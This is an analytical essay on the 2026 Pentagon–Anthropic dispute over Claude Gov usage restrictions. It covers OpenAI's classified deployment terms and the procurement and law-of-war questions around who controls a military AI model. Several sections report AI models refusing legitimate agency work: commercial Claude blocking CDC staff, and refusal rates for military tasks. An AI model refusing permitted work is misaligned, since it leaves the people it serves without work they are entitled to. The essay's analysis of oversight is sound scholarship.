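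The civilian agencies that dropped Claude after President Trump's order give some idea of how easily a customer could replace a model. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is the right approach, though an agency would do better to take it before a crisis. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. A long removal period suggests real dependence, but dependence gives a supplier power over operations only if the supplier can act on it, and Anthropic could not have turned off the deployed model during those months.

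### Control over the next version

The D.C. Circuit majority was worried about versions of Claude that Anthropic had yet to train. Judge Katsas concluded that the department reasonably feared a redesign that would keep Claude from "performing national-security functions that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

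The majority was right that a developer's influence continues after delivery. Anthropic could train the next version of Claude Gov to decline more military work, or decide not to offer a new version at all.

The department also has power at this point. In the California case, it did not dispute that it decides when a new Anthropic model goes into service, and the old one keeps working until then. If a new version refused a whole class of military tasks, tests with realistic prompts should reveal it. Testing is less likely to catch a flaw that someone has hidden so that it appears only in rare circumstances, because testers can try only a limited number of prompts. Every large model carries this risk. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and Judge Lin observed that many vendors could slip unwanted functions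 into an update.

Timing also limits the developer. It would have to settle the new model's behaviour before training and testing were complete, usually without knowing which operations the model would serve. The developer could affect what the force can do next year, which gives it bargaining power in procurement, but it couldn't use a future version to stop a raid tonight. That power depends on how quickly the old version becomes inadequate. In a field that moves this fast, a headquarters that keeps last year's model may soon be at a serious disadvantage. The majority's concern is therefore reasonable for a buyer, but it is weaker evidence that the developer holds an operational veto.

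### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different division of control.

OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud. It does not put them on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone), and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need such deployment. It also runs its own "safety stack", the safeguards around the model, which include classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. The company says it keeps full discretion over the stack, can update the classifiers, and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, with cleared safety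 researchers "in the loop".

OpenAI also agreed to let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic rejected. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the only policy dated in the passage OpenAI published is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* concludes that the wording allows any use the government deems legal.

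By its own description, OpenAI kept more technical means of intervening than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs the classifier that could block a lawful request in the middle of an operation, and it can change that classifier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had vendors who "would never hold any veto power". The Pentagon then signed with OpenAI, which says it controls a filter on live military use.

The Pentagon's position can still be coherent if it objected to a supplier claiming the *right* to forbid lawful uses. OpenAI formally gave up that right, so the Pentagon could demand that it adjust a filter that blocks a lawful use. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to comply, because its promise to allow all lawful purposes conflicts with its full discretion over safeguards, and it published only extracts from the contract.

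The phrase "in the loop" is also vague. An engineer who helps a unit write better prompts has no control over its operations, but one who can read prompts, change a classifier or halt a job may have a good deal of control. OpenAI did not specify which of these its staff can do. It said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but gave no notice period.

### The March 2026 surveillance amendment

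After public criticism of the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Under the new text, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The limit also covers deliberate tracking with personal data the government buys, such as location records from a broker. Axios' sources said the parties had agreed on the language but not yet signed it. Altman said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

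This looks like a fixed exclusion, and the department accepted it within days of threatening Anthropic over a similar one. The Pentagon can reply that the text begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and so adds little to the law. One official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" also give the department some discretion. But the amendment is still tighter than the first version, which covered only "private information".

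### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon also appears to have wanted fewer built-in refusals. Through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a contract document that would require OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number as that document.

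OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft from the department, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The February 27 update has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

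This is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, since OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the department, but it does little to show that OpenAI promised them.

The phrase is also vague, since it sets no number and the document does not identify which requests it covers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably means "little or no safeguards". It might also mean fewer mistaken refusals of ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a targeting cell could hardly use a model that did the same.

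### Google, xAI and a comparison

The Intercept reports that Google and xAI, like OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to develop prototypes for the armed forces, for uses that include logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Hegseth's instruction to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract presumably applies to them too. But even if they accepted the clause, an assessor would still not know who hosts their models, who runs the filters or what the companies can see. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, for example, but says it kept a filter. The table below compares deployments with clearer terms, and an assessor would need Google's and xAI's hosting and support terms before adding them.

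| | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI on classified networks | Commercial Claude at the CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual limits | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful purposes, with limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Anthropic's commercial policy, stricter than the defence one |
| Filter during use | Scores prompts but cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates it | Detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes |
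| What the developer can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines, OpenAI says | Activity that its safeguards flag |
| Means of stopping a model in use | None | Control of the safety stack, and termination for breach | Safeguards can interrupt some activity |
| Evidence | Sworn testimony that the government did not rebut | The company's own account and contract extracts | Court findings |

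### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The clearest example of a built-in refusal in the dispute occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff had the commercial model instead of the government version. The government's lawyers raised the incident repeatedly. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

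The government has a point here. A private company's settings were blocking a public agency's legitimate work, and the agency could not simply order the company to change them. The repair also took time, and Anthropic's emails with Michael described the problem as "now almost resolved". A headquarters tracking a moving target can't wait for that kind of repair the way a health agency often can.

But the incident concerned a product for the general public. It shows what can happen when an agency has the wrong version, but it is little evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses military requests. Even for the CDC, Judge Lin gives no refusal rate, saying only that the model refused "some" prompts. Ramasamy swore that, apart from the contract negotiations, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That is mildly reassuring, but it comes from the seller and does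 not include a count of refusals.

The Pentagon's evaluators could count how often a model refuses legitimate requests, since they already test models with prompts that imitate real work. They would need a large set of requests that military lawyers agree are legitimate, and would have to run them on the exact version and filter settings in service. They should count evasive or half-finished answers separately from outright refusals. They should also report the results by type of task, because an overall average could hide the fact that a model translates everything but refuses every question about targeting. They would have to repeat the count for each new version.

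### An invented example: refusals against a telephone call

Suppose a headquarters sends 5,000 requests a day to a model. The model refuses 1% of them, or 50. Of all the requests, 4%, or 200, are time-critical. If urgency and refusal are independent, meaning that the model refuses urgent requests no more and no less often than others, the expected number of time-critical refusals is:

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 2 a day

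The figure of two time-critical refusals a day is an average. If the requests are also independent of one another, about one day in seven would have none, and about one in twenty would have five or more.

However, refusals are probably not independent of urgency. A request about a strike is probably more urgent than a request to tidy up a briefing, and the model is probably more likely to refuse it. If the model refused 5% of the time-critical requests, the headquarters would face ten such refusals a day, even if the overall refusal rate stayed at 1%.

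Suppose a staff member can do a refused task by hand, or pass it to another model, in ten minutes. Two refusals a day then cause 140 minutes of delay a week. That is more total delay than at a headquarters that needs one exception a week to a fixed exclusion and waits 90 minutes for the developer to answer its call. But if a target will stay put for half an hour, the headquarters can still act after a ten-minute delay, but not after a 90-minute one. The call also lets a person at the company consider the operation and refuse the exception.

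Without the ten-minute fallback, two urgent tasks a day would stop, and the staff might be glad to have a phone number to call. A low refusal rate is therefore only moderately reassuring until someone has checked what the unit can use instead.

### Mistakes to avoid

A usage policy doesn't by itself let a developer block a prohibited use. If the officer planning her drone software has Claude Gov and types the request despite the exclusion, Anthropic can't see the prompt and isn't alerted. The model may write the code or decline, depending on its training, and the contract doesn't affect which it does. Michael's memorandum conflated restrictive terms of service with the danger that Anthropic would disable Claude during combat. A company needs access to a model to disable it, but not to write terms of service for it.

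A developer can keep some control even if its contract has an "any lawful use" clause. If the developer runs the filter, the filter can still block a request, and the military can invoke the clause only afterward.

An investigator can also blame the wrong party for an outage. In the days after President Trump's order, government employees lost access to Claude because their own agencies removed it. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its USAi service, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. To a user, that may look the same as the supplier cutting off access. An investigator should be able to tell from the logs whose account made the change.

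Finally, any finding applies to one version of a model on one host at one time. If Anthropic moved Claude Gov onto servers it ran itself, it could gain the power to suspend service without changing the usage policy.

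## Applying the US rule on inherently governmental functions

US law reserves some work for government personnel because it is so closely tied to the public interest. Lawyers call such work an inherently governmental function, and commanding military forces is a standard example. The rule binds agencies, not suppliers, so if the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic did hand over part of command, the Pentagon broke the rule by signing it.

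### Where the definition comes from

Congress defined "inherently governmental function" in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, which requires agencies to publish lists of the work their employees do that contractors could do instead. A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include using discretion in applying federal authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government. They typically bind the United States "to take or not to take some action", advance its interests by military action, significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons, or direct federal officers or employees. Giving officials information, advice or recommendations normally falls outside the definition.

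The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had its own version of the rule in Circular A-76, which governed competitions between federal staff and contractors for the same work. The 2003 edition reserved work for federal staff only if it required "substantial" discretion. Congress has blocked new competitions under the circular since fiscal year 2008, so it now matters mainly as the source of a test that later guidance adopted.

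Several definitions were in use, so Congress told OMB to settle on one. In response, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains that the letter keeps the FAIR Act's definition and adds two tests for applying it. The office at first addressed the letter only to civilian departments by mistake. The Federal Register's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012) records the correction, which made clear that the letter also covers defence agencies.

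An appendix to the letter lists functions that agencies may not contract out. It includes "the command of military forces", especially the leadership of personnel in combat or combat support roles. It also includes combat itself, which the office added after a public consultation. About 30,000 people had sent a form letter asking for a much longer list that included all intelligence activities and the maintenance and repair of weapons. The office did not go that far, so a company does not perform an inherently governmental function merely by maintaining a weapon.

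The Pentagon's own instruction on which jobs contractors may do, Department of Defense Instruction 1100.22, reserves the direction and control of combat for government personnel. This applies even outside the theatre of operations, for example to the crew of a drone flown from another continent. Contractors may still give technical advice on operating a weapon system or provide other support that involves no discretion. The department had to use this instruction when it certified that a contract contained no inherently governmental work, according to CustomsMobile's *207.503 Policy*, an unofficial copy of the Pentagon's supplement to the acquisition regulation as it stood in 2025.

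### What the 2025–2026 rewrite changed

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, prohibits agencies from using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions. The government has been rewriting the whole regulation since 2025, but has so far reworded this prohibition without changing its substance.

| Text | Status | Wording on command | Separate entry for combat |
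|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Letter 11-01 (2011) | Guidance to agencies | "The command of military forces" | Yes |
| FAR 7.503, as codified in March 2026 | Regulation | "The command of military forces" | No |
| FAR 7.503, as rewritten in the overhaul | Interim text that agencies adopt by a formal deviation | "Commanding military forces" | No |

The codified wording is in *7.503 Policy*, and the interim wording is in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts. The interim wording is therefore probably the one to cite for a current contract, once the reader has confirmed that the contracting agency adopted that part.

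On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council proposed in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) to make the overhaul permanent and move the policy from subpart 7.5 to subpart 37.3, among the rules on service contracts. The council described this as a reorganisation, and Schwabe, another law firm, agrees in its summary, *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, that the substantive standard carries over. Comments closed in July, and the council gave no date for a final rule.

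The FAR's list of inherently governmental functions still omits combat, although the Office of Federal Procurement Policy promised in 2011 to bring the regulation into line with its letter, which includes it. The omission makes little practical difference because the FAR's list is not exhaustive, but the letter is the correct source to cite for the claim that combat is inherently governmental.

### Agreements the rule may not reach

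Before applying any test, an assessor should check what kind of agreement the parties signed, because the FAR's subpart covers contracts for services. A licence for a copy of a model looks more like the purchase of a product, while running a model in the cloud and lending engineers to the customer look like services. Under the June proposal, coverage would depend on whether the contract's primary purpose is to obtain services.

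Anthropic announced its July 2025 award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type that Congress lets the Pentagon use for research and prototypes. The FAR generally does not govern these agreements. The policy letter concerns companies that supply an agency under a federal procurement contract, so it is doubtful that the letter applies to Anthropic's agreement. The Pentagon uses Claude through Palantir under other contracts, which the FAR may well cover.

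Still, if the government cannot lawfully contract out command through an ordinary purchase, it would have trouble defending the same transfer in a prototype agreement. The tests are therefore worth applying even where their legal force is uncertain.

### How the two tests work

An assessor first checks whether the function is on the lists or reserved by statute. If so, the inquiry ends. If not, the assessor applies the policy letter's two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

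Under one test, based on the nature of the function, work that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States is inherently governmental, however little judgment it takes. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives the examples of representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person and sentencing a convict to prison. The office conceded that this test may be of limited value, and it is of limited value for AI because developers' employees do not perform acts like these.

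The discretion test, which came from Circular A-76, does more of the work. It breaks down into four questions:

1. Does the contractor exercise discretion?
2. Did the government have at least two courses of action open to it?
3. Does the contractor's choice commit the government to one of them?
4. Has the government already set a range of acceptable decisions, and can its officials oversee the contractor's choice and, where necessary, have the final say?

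A function is inherently governmental if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. The answer to the fourth is yes only if both of its parts are satisfied, so a written range of decisions without any oversight is not enough.

The letter also warns that contractors who make no formal decisions can still "effectively preempt" an official's decision if their involvement is extensive enough or their product is close enough to the agency's final one. Agencies should therefore consider whether time constraints or the operational environment will weaken an official's power of final approval. The office's example is guarding people in a volatile, high-risk place. This work may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what will happen or say in advance what conduct is acceptable, even though guarding a building usually is not.

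### Fixed exclusions

The officer's contract at the overseas headquarters forbids using the model for lethal autonomous warfare. No list of inherently governmental functions includes imposing a restriction like this. Forbidding a use of one's product is not a sovereign power either, since private firms routinely do it when they license software to each other.

The company chose what to sell, but under the discretion test, the act that committed the government was the decision to buy on those terms, which government officials made. That decision is itself reserved for officials, because the lists classify both determining what an agency will acquire and approving contract documents as inherently governmental. After the purchase, the company has nothing left to decide.

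The FAIR Act's definition covers value judgments only "in making decisions for the Federal Government". The government can object that Anthropic's reasons were partly moral and so involved value judgments, but a company that declines to sell something on moral grounds is deciding about its own conduct. The Pentagon may think the reasons presumptuous, but the refusal would not be an act of government even if they were bad.

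The FAR's paperwork requirement gives the government a better argument. Before an agency solicits offers, an official must certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental, and must consider how far "conditions and facts restrict the discretionary authority" of the officials who will use the work. A usage restriction does narrow what an official can do with the model. But the certificate covers functions that the contractor will perform, and under a fixed exclusion the contractor performs none, so the exclusion looks like a limit on what the government bought.

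That conclusion holds only as long as the military applies the clause itself. If the company interprets the exclusion for each mission, it is in effect approving each one.

### Case-by-case approval

Suppose the contract lets the company grant exceptions, and the officer calls to ask for one. The person who answers isn't commanding troops as the lists use the term, because he gives no orders, but the discretion test is harder to pass.

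The person who answers an exception request for the company exercises discretion, since he can agree or refuse. The commander has at least two options: use the model for the strike or do something else. If the contract sets no standard for granting exceptions, there is no range of acceptable decisions, and if the company's answer is final, no official can approve or reverse it. If both conditions hold, the answer to both parts of the fourth question is no. The result then depends on whether the company's answer commits the government.

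A developer that allows its model to be used in a strike does not bind the United States to act, because the commander can still call off the strike. Refusing removes one option, but the commander still decides if the headquarters has a substitute. If nothing else will work before the target moves, the refusal prevents the strike, and the definition of an inherently governmental function expressly includes binding the United States "not to take some action".

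The developer's answer is that even then it is deciding for itself whether to extend its product to a new use, and is not deciding anything *for the government*. That would be enough for most suppliers. A parts manufacturer that turns down a rush order, for example, does not take part in military command. The answer is weaker here because the company would have to weigh the mission before deciding. It would be judging whether a strike is worth the risk, which is the commander's decision to make, and its judgment would affect the operation.

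A company comes closest to exercising discretion for the government when it approves exceptions to its usage restrictions case by case. It performs an inherently governmental function when its decision is final, follows no agreed standard and leaves the commander no workable alternative. This is true even though exceptions can only widen the commander's options, because the rule concerns who makes the decision.

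Under the tests, the same telephone call raises no problem if the company only advises. Its engineer could say that the model misidentifies vehicles at dusk and that he would not trust it for this strike. Such advice is normally outside the definition, as long as the officer can still go ahead after hearing it.

### Support that needs closer supervision

Some functions fall between reserved work and ordinary contracting because they are "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones. Contractors may perform them, but the agency must give special consideration to using its own employees and must supervise any contractor more closely. The Pentagon must also, by statute, minimise its reliance on contractors for such work as far as practicable. The policy letter's examples are mostly office tasks, such as drafting policy documents, analysing options, advising a board that selects contractors,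 and interpreting regulations for officials.

An AI developer's engineers could easily fall into this category. OpenAI's cleared engineers help the government use the company's models, and if they help a planning staff compare options for a strike, their work closely resembles the listed work. In that case, the agency should define the range of decisions they may make, assign enough qualified staff to oversee them, and arrange for an official to review or approve their work.

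Work closely associated with inherently governmental functions can also become inherently governmental over time. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to keep reviewing contracts after signature, because a contractor hired to analyse options may gradually start choosing between them. The same could happen when a company grants exceptions to its usage restrictions by telephone. A headquarters that begins by asking the company what the model can do may, after a few months, have stopped acting without the company's approval.

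### Built-in refusals

All these texts assume that a person makes the contractor's decisions. When a refusal is built into an AI system, nobody at the developer decides on the individual request, so an assessor can apply the rule only to the choices the developer made beforehand.

Those choices involve discretion of a kind the policy letter allows. Contractors "routinely, and properly" decide what techniques and procedures to use unless the contract specifies them. A developer that trains its model to decline certain classes of request decides how its product behaves, without a particular mission in mind. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude Gov before putting it into service. Accepting or rejecting a contractor's product is also on the list of reserved functions, so an official again makes the choice that commits the government.

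Problems arise when the user can't get around the refusal. If the military runs the filter, an official can override it, as the letter requires. Nobody can override a trained refusal on the spot, but if the staff can do the task another way in time, the refusal doesn't commit the government to anything. If they can't, the refusal has stopped a step of the operation, though without anyone at the company exercising judgment about it. That is a serious defect in the product, but it is hard to call it performing a governmental function.

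The rule is more relevant to the requests a model answers than to those it refuses. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warns against "rubber stamp" approval, where the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and can't evaluate the work or consider alternatives. An officer who accepts a model's ranking of targets because she has neither the time nor the means to check it comes close to this. The office was writing about price negotiations, but the same concern applies here. A supplier with no usage restrictions could preempt a commander's judgment in this way, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent it.

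### The power to suspend

The two tests concern functions that someone performs, so they have little application to a power that nobody has used yet. The policy letter addresses the danger separately, under "critical functions", which are those an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of its operations. Contractors may perform these functions, but the agency must have enough capacity of its own to manage the work. It must also be able to continue critical operations if the contractor defaults, using in-house resources, another contractor or both.

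If a developer could switch off its model, the rule makes the Pentagon responsible for knowing which operations would stop and for having a replacement ready. Similarly, a caterer that walks out can halt work at a military base, and the Pentagon can address that risk by having another caterer available.

Using the power during an operation would be different. If the company's leaders learned of a raid, disapproved and shut the model down, they would be choosing between courses of action with no agreed range of decisions and no official able to overrule them. If the raid then failed because the model was unavailable, they would have met every part of the discretion test in substance, whatever the contract said about termination. Anthropic could not have shut down Claude Gov this way. But OpenAI runs the filter on its classified deployment, so an assessor would want to know whether a Pentagon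 official can order a change to the filter during an operation.

### Consent, and whether dependence uses it up

Developers can reply that the government read the terms, had other suppliers to choose from and signed. On this view, the government exercised whatever discretion the situation called for when it signed.

The government's consent is a very strong reply when the restriction is a fixed exclusion, for the reasons already given, but it fails when the developer approves uses case by case. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy wrote that agencies should "in no case" consider contracting out a function that is on the list of inherently governmental functions or meets the definition. If the final decision on a strike is reserved to government personnel, a contracting officer has no power to transfer it to a developer, and signing a contract that does so is a mistake.

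The government's rejoinder is that a headquarters may become dependent on the model after it accepts the exclusion. In January the model may be one tool among several, but by autumn the headquarters may have built its planning around it. It then no longer has the freedom it had in January, and the company's refusal constrains it in a way that no one considered at signing. The policy letter gives this argument some support, since agencies are to look at the totality of circumstances in which the work is done, and officials able to make independent judgments must remain available throughout the contract.

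But dependence on a supplier is common, and the rule deals with it by requiring agencies to keep or rebuild their own capacity. During the 2010 consultation, a few respondents proposed a further "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved a function for the government whenever handing it to outsiders created serious risks because the government could not be sure of controlling them. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic describes nearly the same risk. The office rejected the test because it doubted that the test would identify significantly different functions and feared that it would cause confusion. If dependence alone made a refusal an act of governing, the only maker of an aircraft part would be exercising command whenever it declined a purchase order.

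The rejoinder succeeds in one situation, where the contract ties the military to the developer's usage policy "as amended". The company can then add an exclusion after the military has come to rely on the model. The government never exercised its discretion over the new term and may be unable to refuse it. The contract can avoid this by fixing the policy at signature, or by giving the military a right to keep using the old version under the old terms for long enough to replace it. The time needed will depend on the system.

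### The constitutional rule on private delegation

The procurement rules are backed by a constitutional doctrine that limits how far the government may hand public power to private bodies. The classic case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), which concerned a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests were opposed to those of the firms they would regulate.

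Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a revised scheme. Producers now proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Because the industry worked subordinately to the commission, Congress had not given the industry the power to make law. Courts have relied on that distinction ever since.

The Supreme Court applied it most recently in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies to pay for service in poor and rural areas, and a private non-profit company calculates the projections used to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The company advises and administers under the commission's control, and may not make policy. The commission chooses the company's board, approves its budget, and can revise the projections before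 they take effect.

In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down a horseracing law because the Federal Trade Commission had no power to revise the rules that a private authority wrote. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the amended law the following year.

For a developer, being "subordinate to the agency" would mean that the Pentagon sets the standard for exceptions and that an officer has both the authority and the time to overrule the company's answer. The FCC has two weeks to correct the projections for a quarterly charge, but a headquarters following a vehicle may have minutes. Under this test, a company could have its engineer give advice on exceptions but could not have the final word.

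The first question is whether the developer holds any public power. The coal producers could impose wages on competitors who had never agreed to them, whereas a usage restriction binds a customer who accepted it, and the developer is withholding its own product. In Currin v. Wallace (1939), a closer comparison, the Secretary of Agriculture could not impose federal inspection on a tobacco market unless two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. The growers had a veto, but the Court found no unlawful delegation because Congress had merely put a condition on its own regulation.

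The government could distinguish Currin by pointing out that Congress imposed that condition by statute, while a contracting officer who agrees to an exclusion is limiting what the President's commanders can do with a tool. The distinction is fair, but it carries less weight because the exclusion doesn't limit the commanders' authority. They may still order any lawful operation and carry it out by other means. Under current doctrine, a fixed exclusion is very unlikely to be unconstitutional. A requirement for case-by-case approval is at least arguably unconstitutional, if a court ever reached the question.

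### Who can enforce the rule

A court is unlikely to settle whether a developer's usage restrictions amount to an inherently governmental function. The policy letter creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy added that no one should use it as a basis for challenging an agency's decision. A constitutional ruling might not settle the question either, because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, a court could declare a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test without necessarily barring the executive branch from contracting it out.

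Enforcement falls mostly to the agency that wrote the contract. Its officials certify in advance that the work is not reserved for government employees, and they resolve disagreements under the agency's own procedures. If they later find a contractor doing reserved work, they must take prompt corrective action, which may mean tighter supervision, bringing the work in-house or ending that part of the contract. OMB may review an agency's classification and change it.

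A bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that a solicitation would give contractors work that only the government may do. Such protests rarely succeed. In 2006 the office rejected one by Brian X. Scott, who argued that the military was unlawfully seeking private armed forces when it solicited armed security in Iraq. The constitutional doctrine has also rarely succeeded in the Supreme Court, which has not struck down a federal law for delegating power to a private body since Carter Coal.

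In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon officials who made the accusation were also best placed to invoke the rule. If they believed that the company held part of command, they could have classified the approval of exceptions as inherently governmental and removed it from the agreement, leaving the two exclusions to ordinary bargaining. That would have dealt with the alleged approval role without calling the company a security risk. But the Pentagon would have had to admit that it had agreed to the arrangement, and the military would not have gained any additional uses of Claude.

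## Applying the laws of war on taking part in hostilities and on commanders' liability

US procurement rules limit which functions the Pentagon may delegate to a contractor. The laws of war apply whatever the contract says, and they bind the enemy too. Two of their rules are relevant to a developer's part in military operations. The rule on direct participation in hostilities determines when a civilian is so directly involved in the fighting that the enemy may lawfully attack them. The rule on superior responsibility determines when a person is criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit.

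Neither rule defines command, but both help to identify it. A civilian who commanded an operation would be taking a direct part in hostilities, but so would a lookout, who commands nobody. So if a developer's staff took no direct part in hostilities, that is good evidence that they did not command anything, while direct participation would not settle whether they did.

### When a civilian loses protection from attack

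Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An engineer who loses this protection is a lawful target for as long as her participation lasts. The enemy need not count harm to her when it weighs an attack's likely harm to civilians. She also lacks a soldier's right to fight, so the enemy may prosecute her if it captures her.

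The protocol does not define taking a direct part. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, usually called the ICRC, published interpretive guidance with three criteria, all of which an act must meet:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
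3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

The harm need only be likely, and it need not involve violence. The ICRC's examples include tapping the phones of an enemy's high command, interfering with military computer networks, and passing on targeting information for an attack. Distance doesn't matter, so a civilian who steers an armed drone from another continent takes a direct part in hostilities.

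The requirement of direct causation excludes far more people. Research, weapons design and weapons production build up an army's capacity to do harm, but they normally don't cause the harm directly. Whether the army could have managed without the work isn't decisive. Ammunition workers may be indispensable and still keep their civilian protection, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others would have been enough.

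Belligerent nexus depends on the act's objective purpose and generally not on the person's state of mind. Someone who steals army equipment for private use may weaken that army, but he isn't acting in support of its enemy. States differ on whether intent matters. *Will the centre hold?* (2023), an article about civilians on the digital battlefield, cites the Danish and Norwegian military manuals as taking it into account.

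The guidance is influential but not binding. The ICRC had hoped for a text that all its experts could accept, but gave up that aim when they could not agree (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, *Crowdsourced War*, 2025).

### The broader American approach

The United States never ratified the protocol. It accepts that civilians who join the fighting lose their protection, but it does not accept Article 51(3) as drafted, or significant parts of the ICRC's guidance, as customary law. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) lists considerations instead of fixed criteria. They include how much harm the act does, whether the harm would have happened without it, how close the act is to the fighting, how much it matters to the war effort, and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC, a private organisation, with the United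 States, which had by then been fighting for more than fifteen years.

Two passages in the manual are directly relevant to command. One of the considerations for whether someone is taking part in hostilities is whether the activity involves deciding how to conduct them, such as whether to use combat power. The manual's examples of taking part also include planning or authorising a combat operation, even by someone who never handles a weapon.

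Under the American approach, civilians far from the front can lose their protection from attack. The manual quotes a 1989 Army legal memorandum arguing that civilians on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were liable to attack because their work was so important. Yet workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting normally keep theirs. Hathaway and colleagues call the American approach "broad" and the ICRC's "narrow", and describe a large contested area between them. For instance, the Army's school for military lawyers has argued that a contractor's technical adviser takes a direct part in hostilities if he works with troops daily to make a weapon system more effective.

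Official permission to accompany a force does not make a contractor a combatant. Under the rule on direct participation in hostilities, the Department of Defense classes people with this permission as civilians, so the enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part. If captured, they are entitled to prisoner-of-war status under the Third Geneva Convention. An engineer working from an office in California usually has no such permission, but she has the same protection from attack.

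### Restrictions and refusals

A usage restriction that stops American officers from using a model for a certain task could harm the US military but not its enemy. Under the criteria, a developer could therefore take part in hostilities through a restriction only by harming its own country's forces in support of their enemy.

The ICRC discusses the very similar case of a civilian who refuses to serve "as an informant, scout or lookout". Whatever his motives, the refusal does not reach the threshold of harm, because merely failing to help a party's operations does not harm them.

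A fixed exclusion fits this example well. Anthropic declined in advance to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which left the military no weaker than if the company had never offered a model. Whether the company's reasons were technical or moral does not matter. The D.C. Circuit majority also set motive aside, though in that case doing so worked against the company.

The government can object that the scout in the example never promised anything, whereas a military customer makes plans that depend on its supplier. This objection is strong when a supplier later changes its terms, but weak when the military accepted the exclusion at signing.

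Built-in refusals are even further from hostilities, because nobody at the developer is acting when a model declines a request. The ICRC limits direct participation to specific hostile acts, and a person's job or general intentions are not enough.

If a company considers requests for exceptions and refuses one for a particular strike, its refusal is more deliberate because it knows about that strike. The refusal is still a failure to help, and by the ICRC's reasoning it does not meet the threshold of harm.

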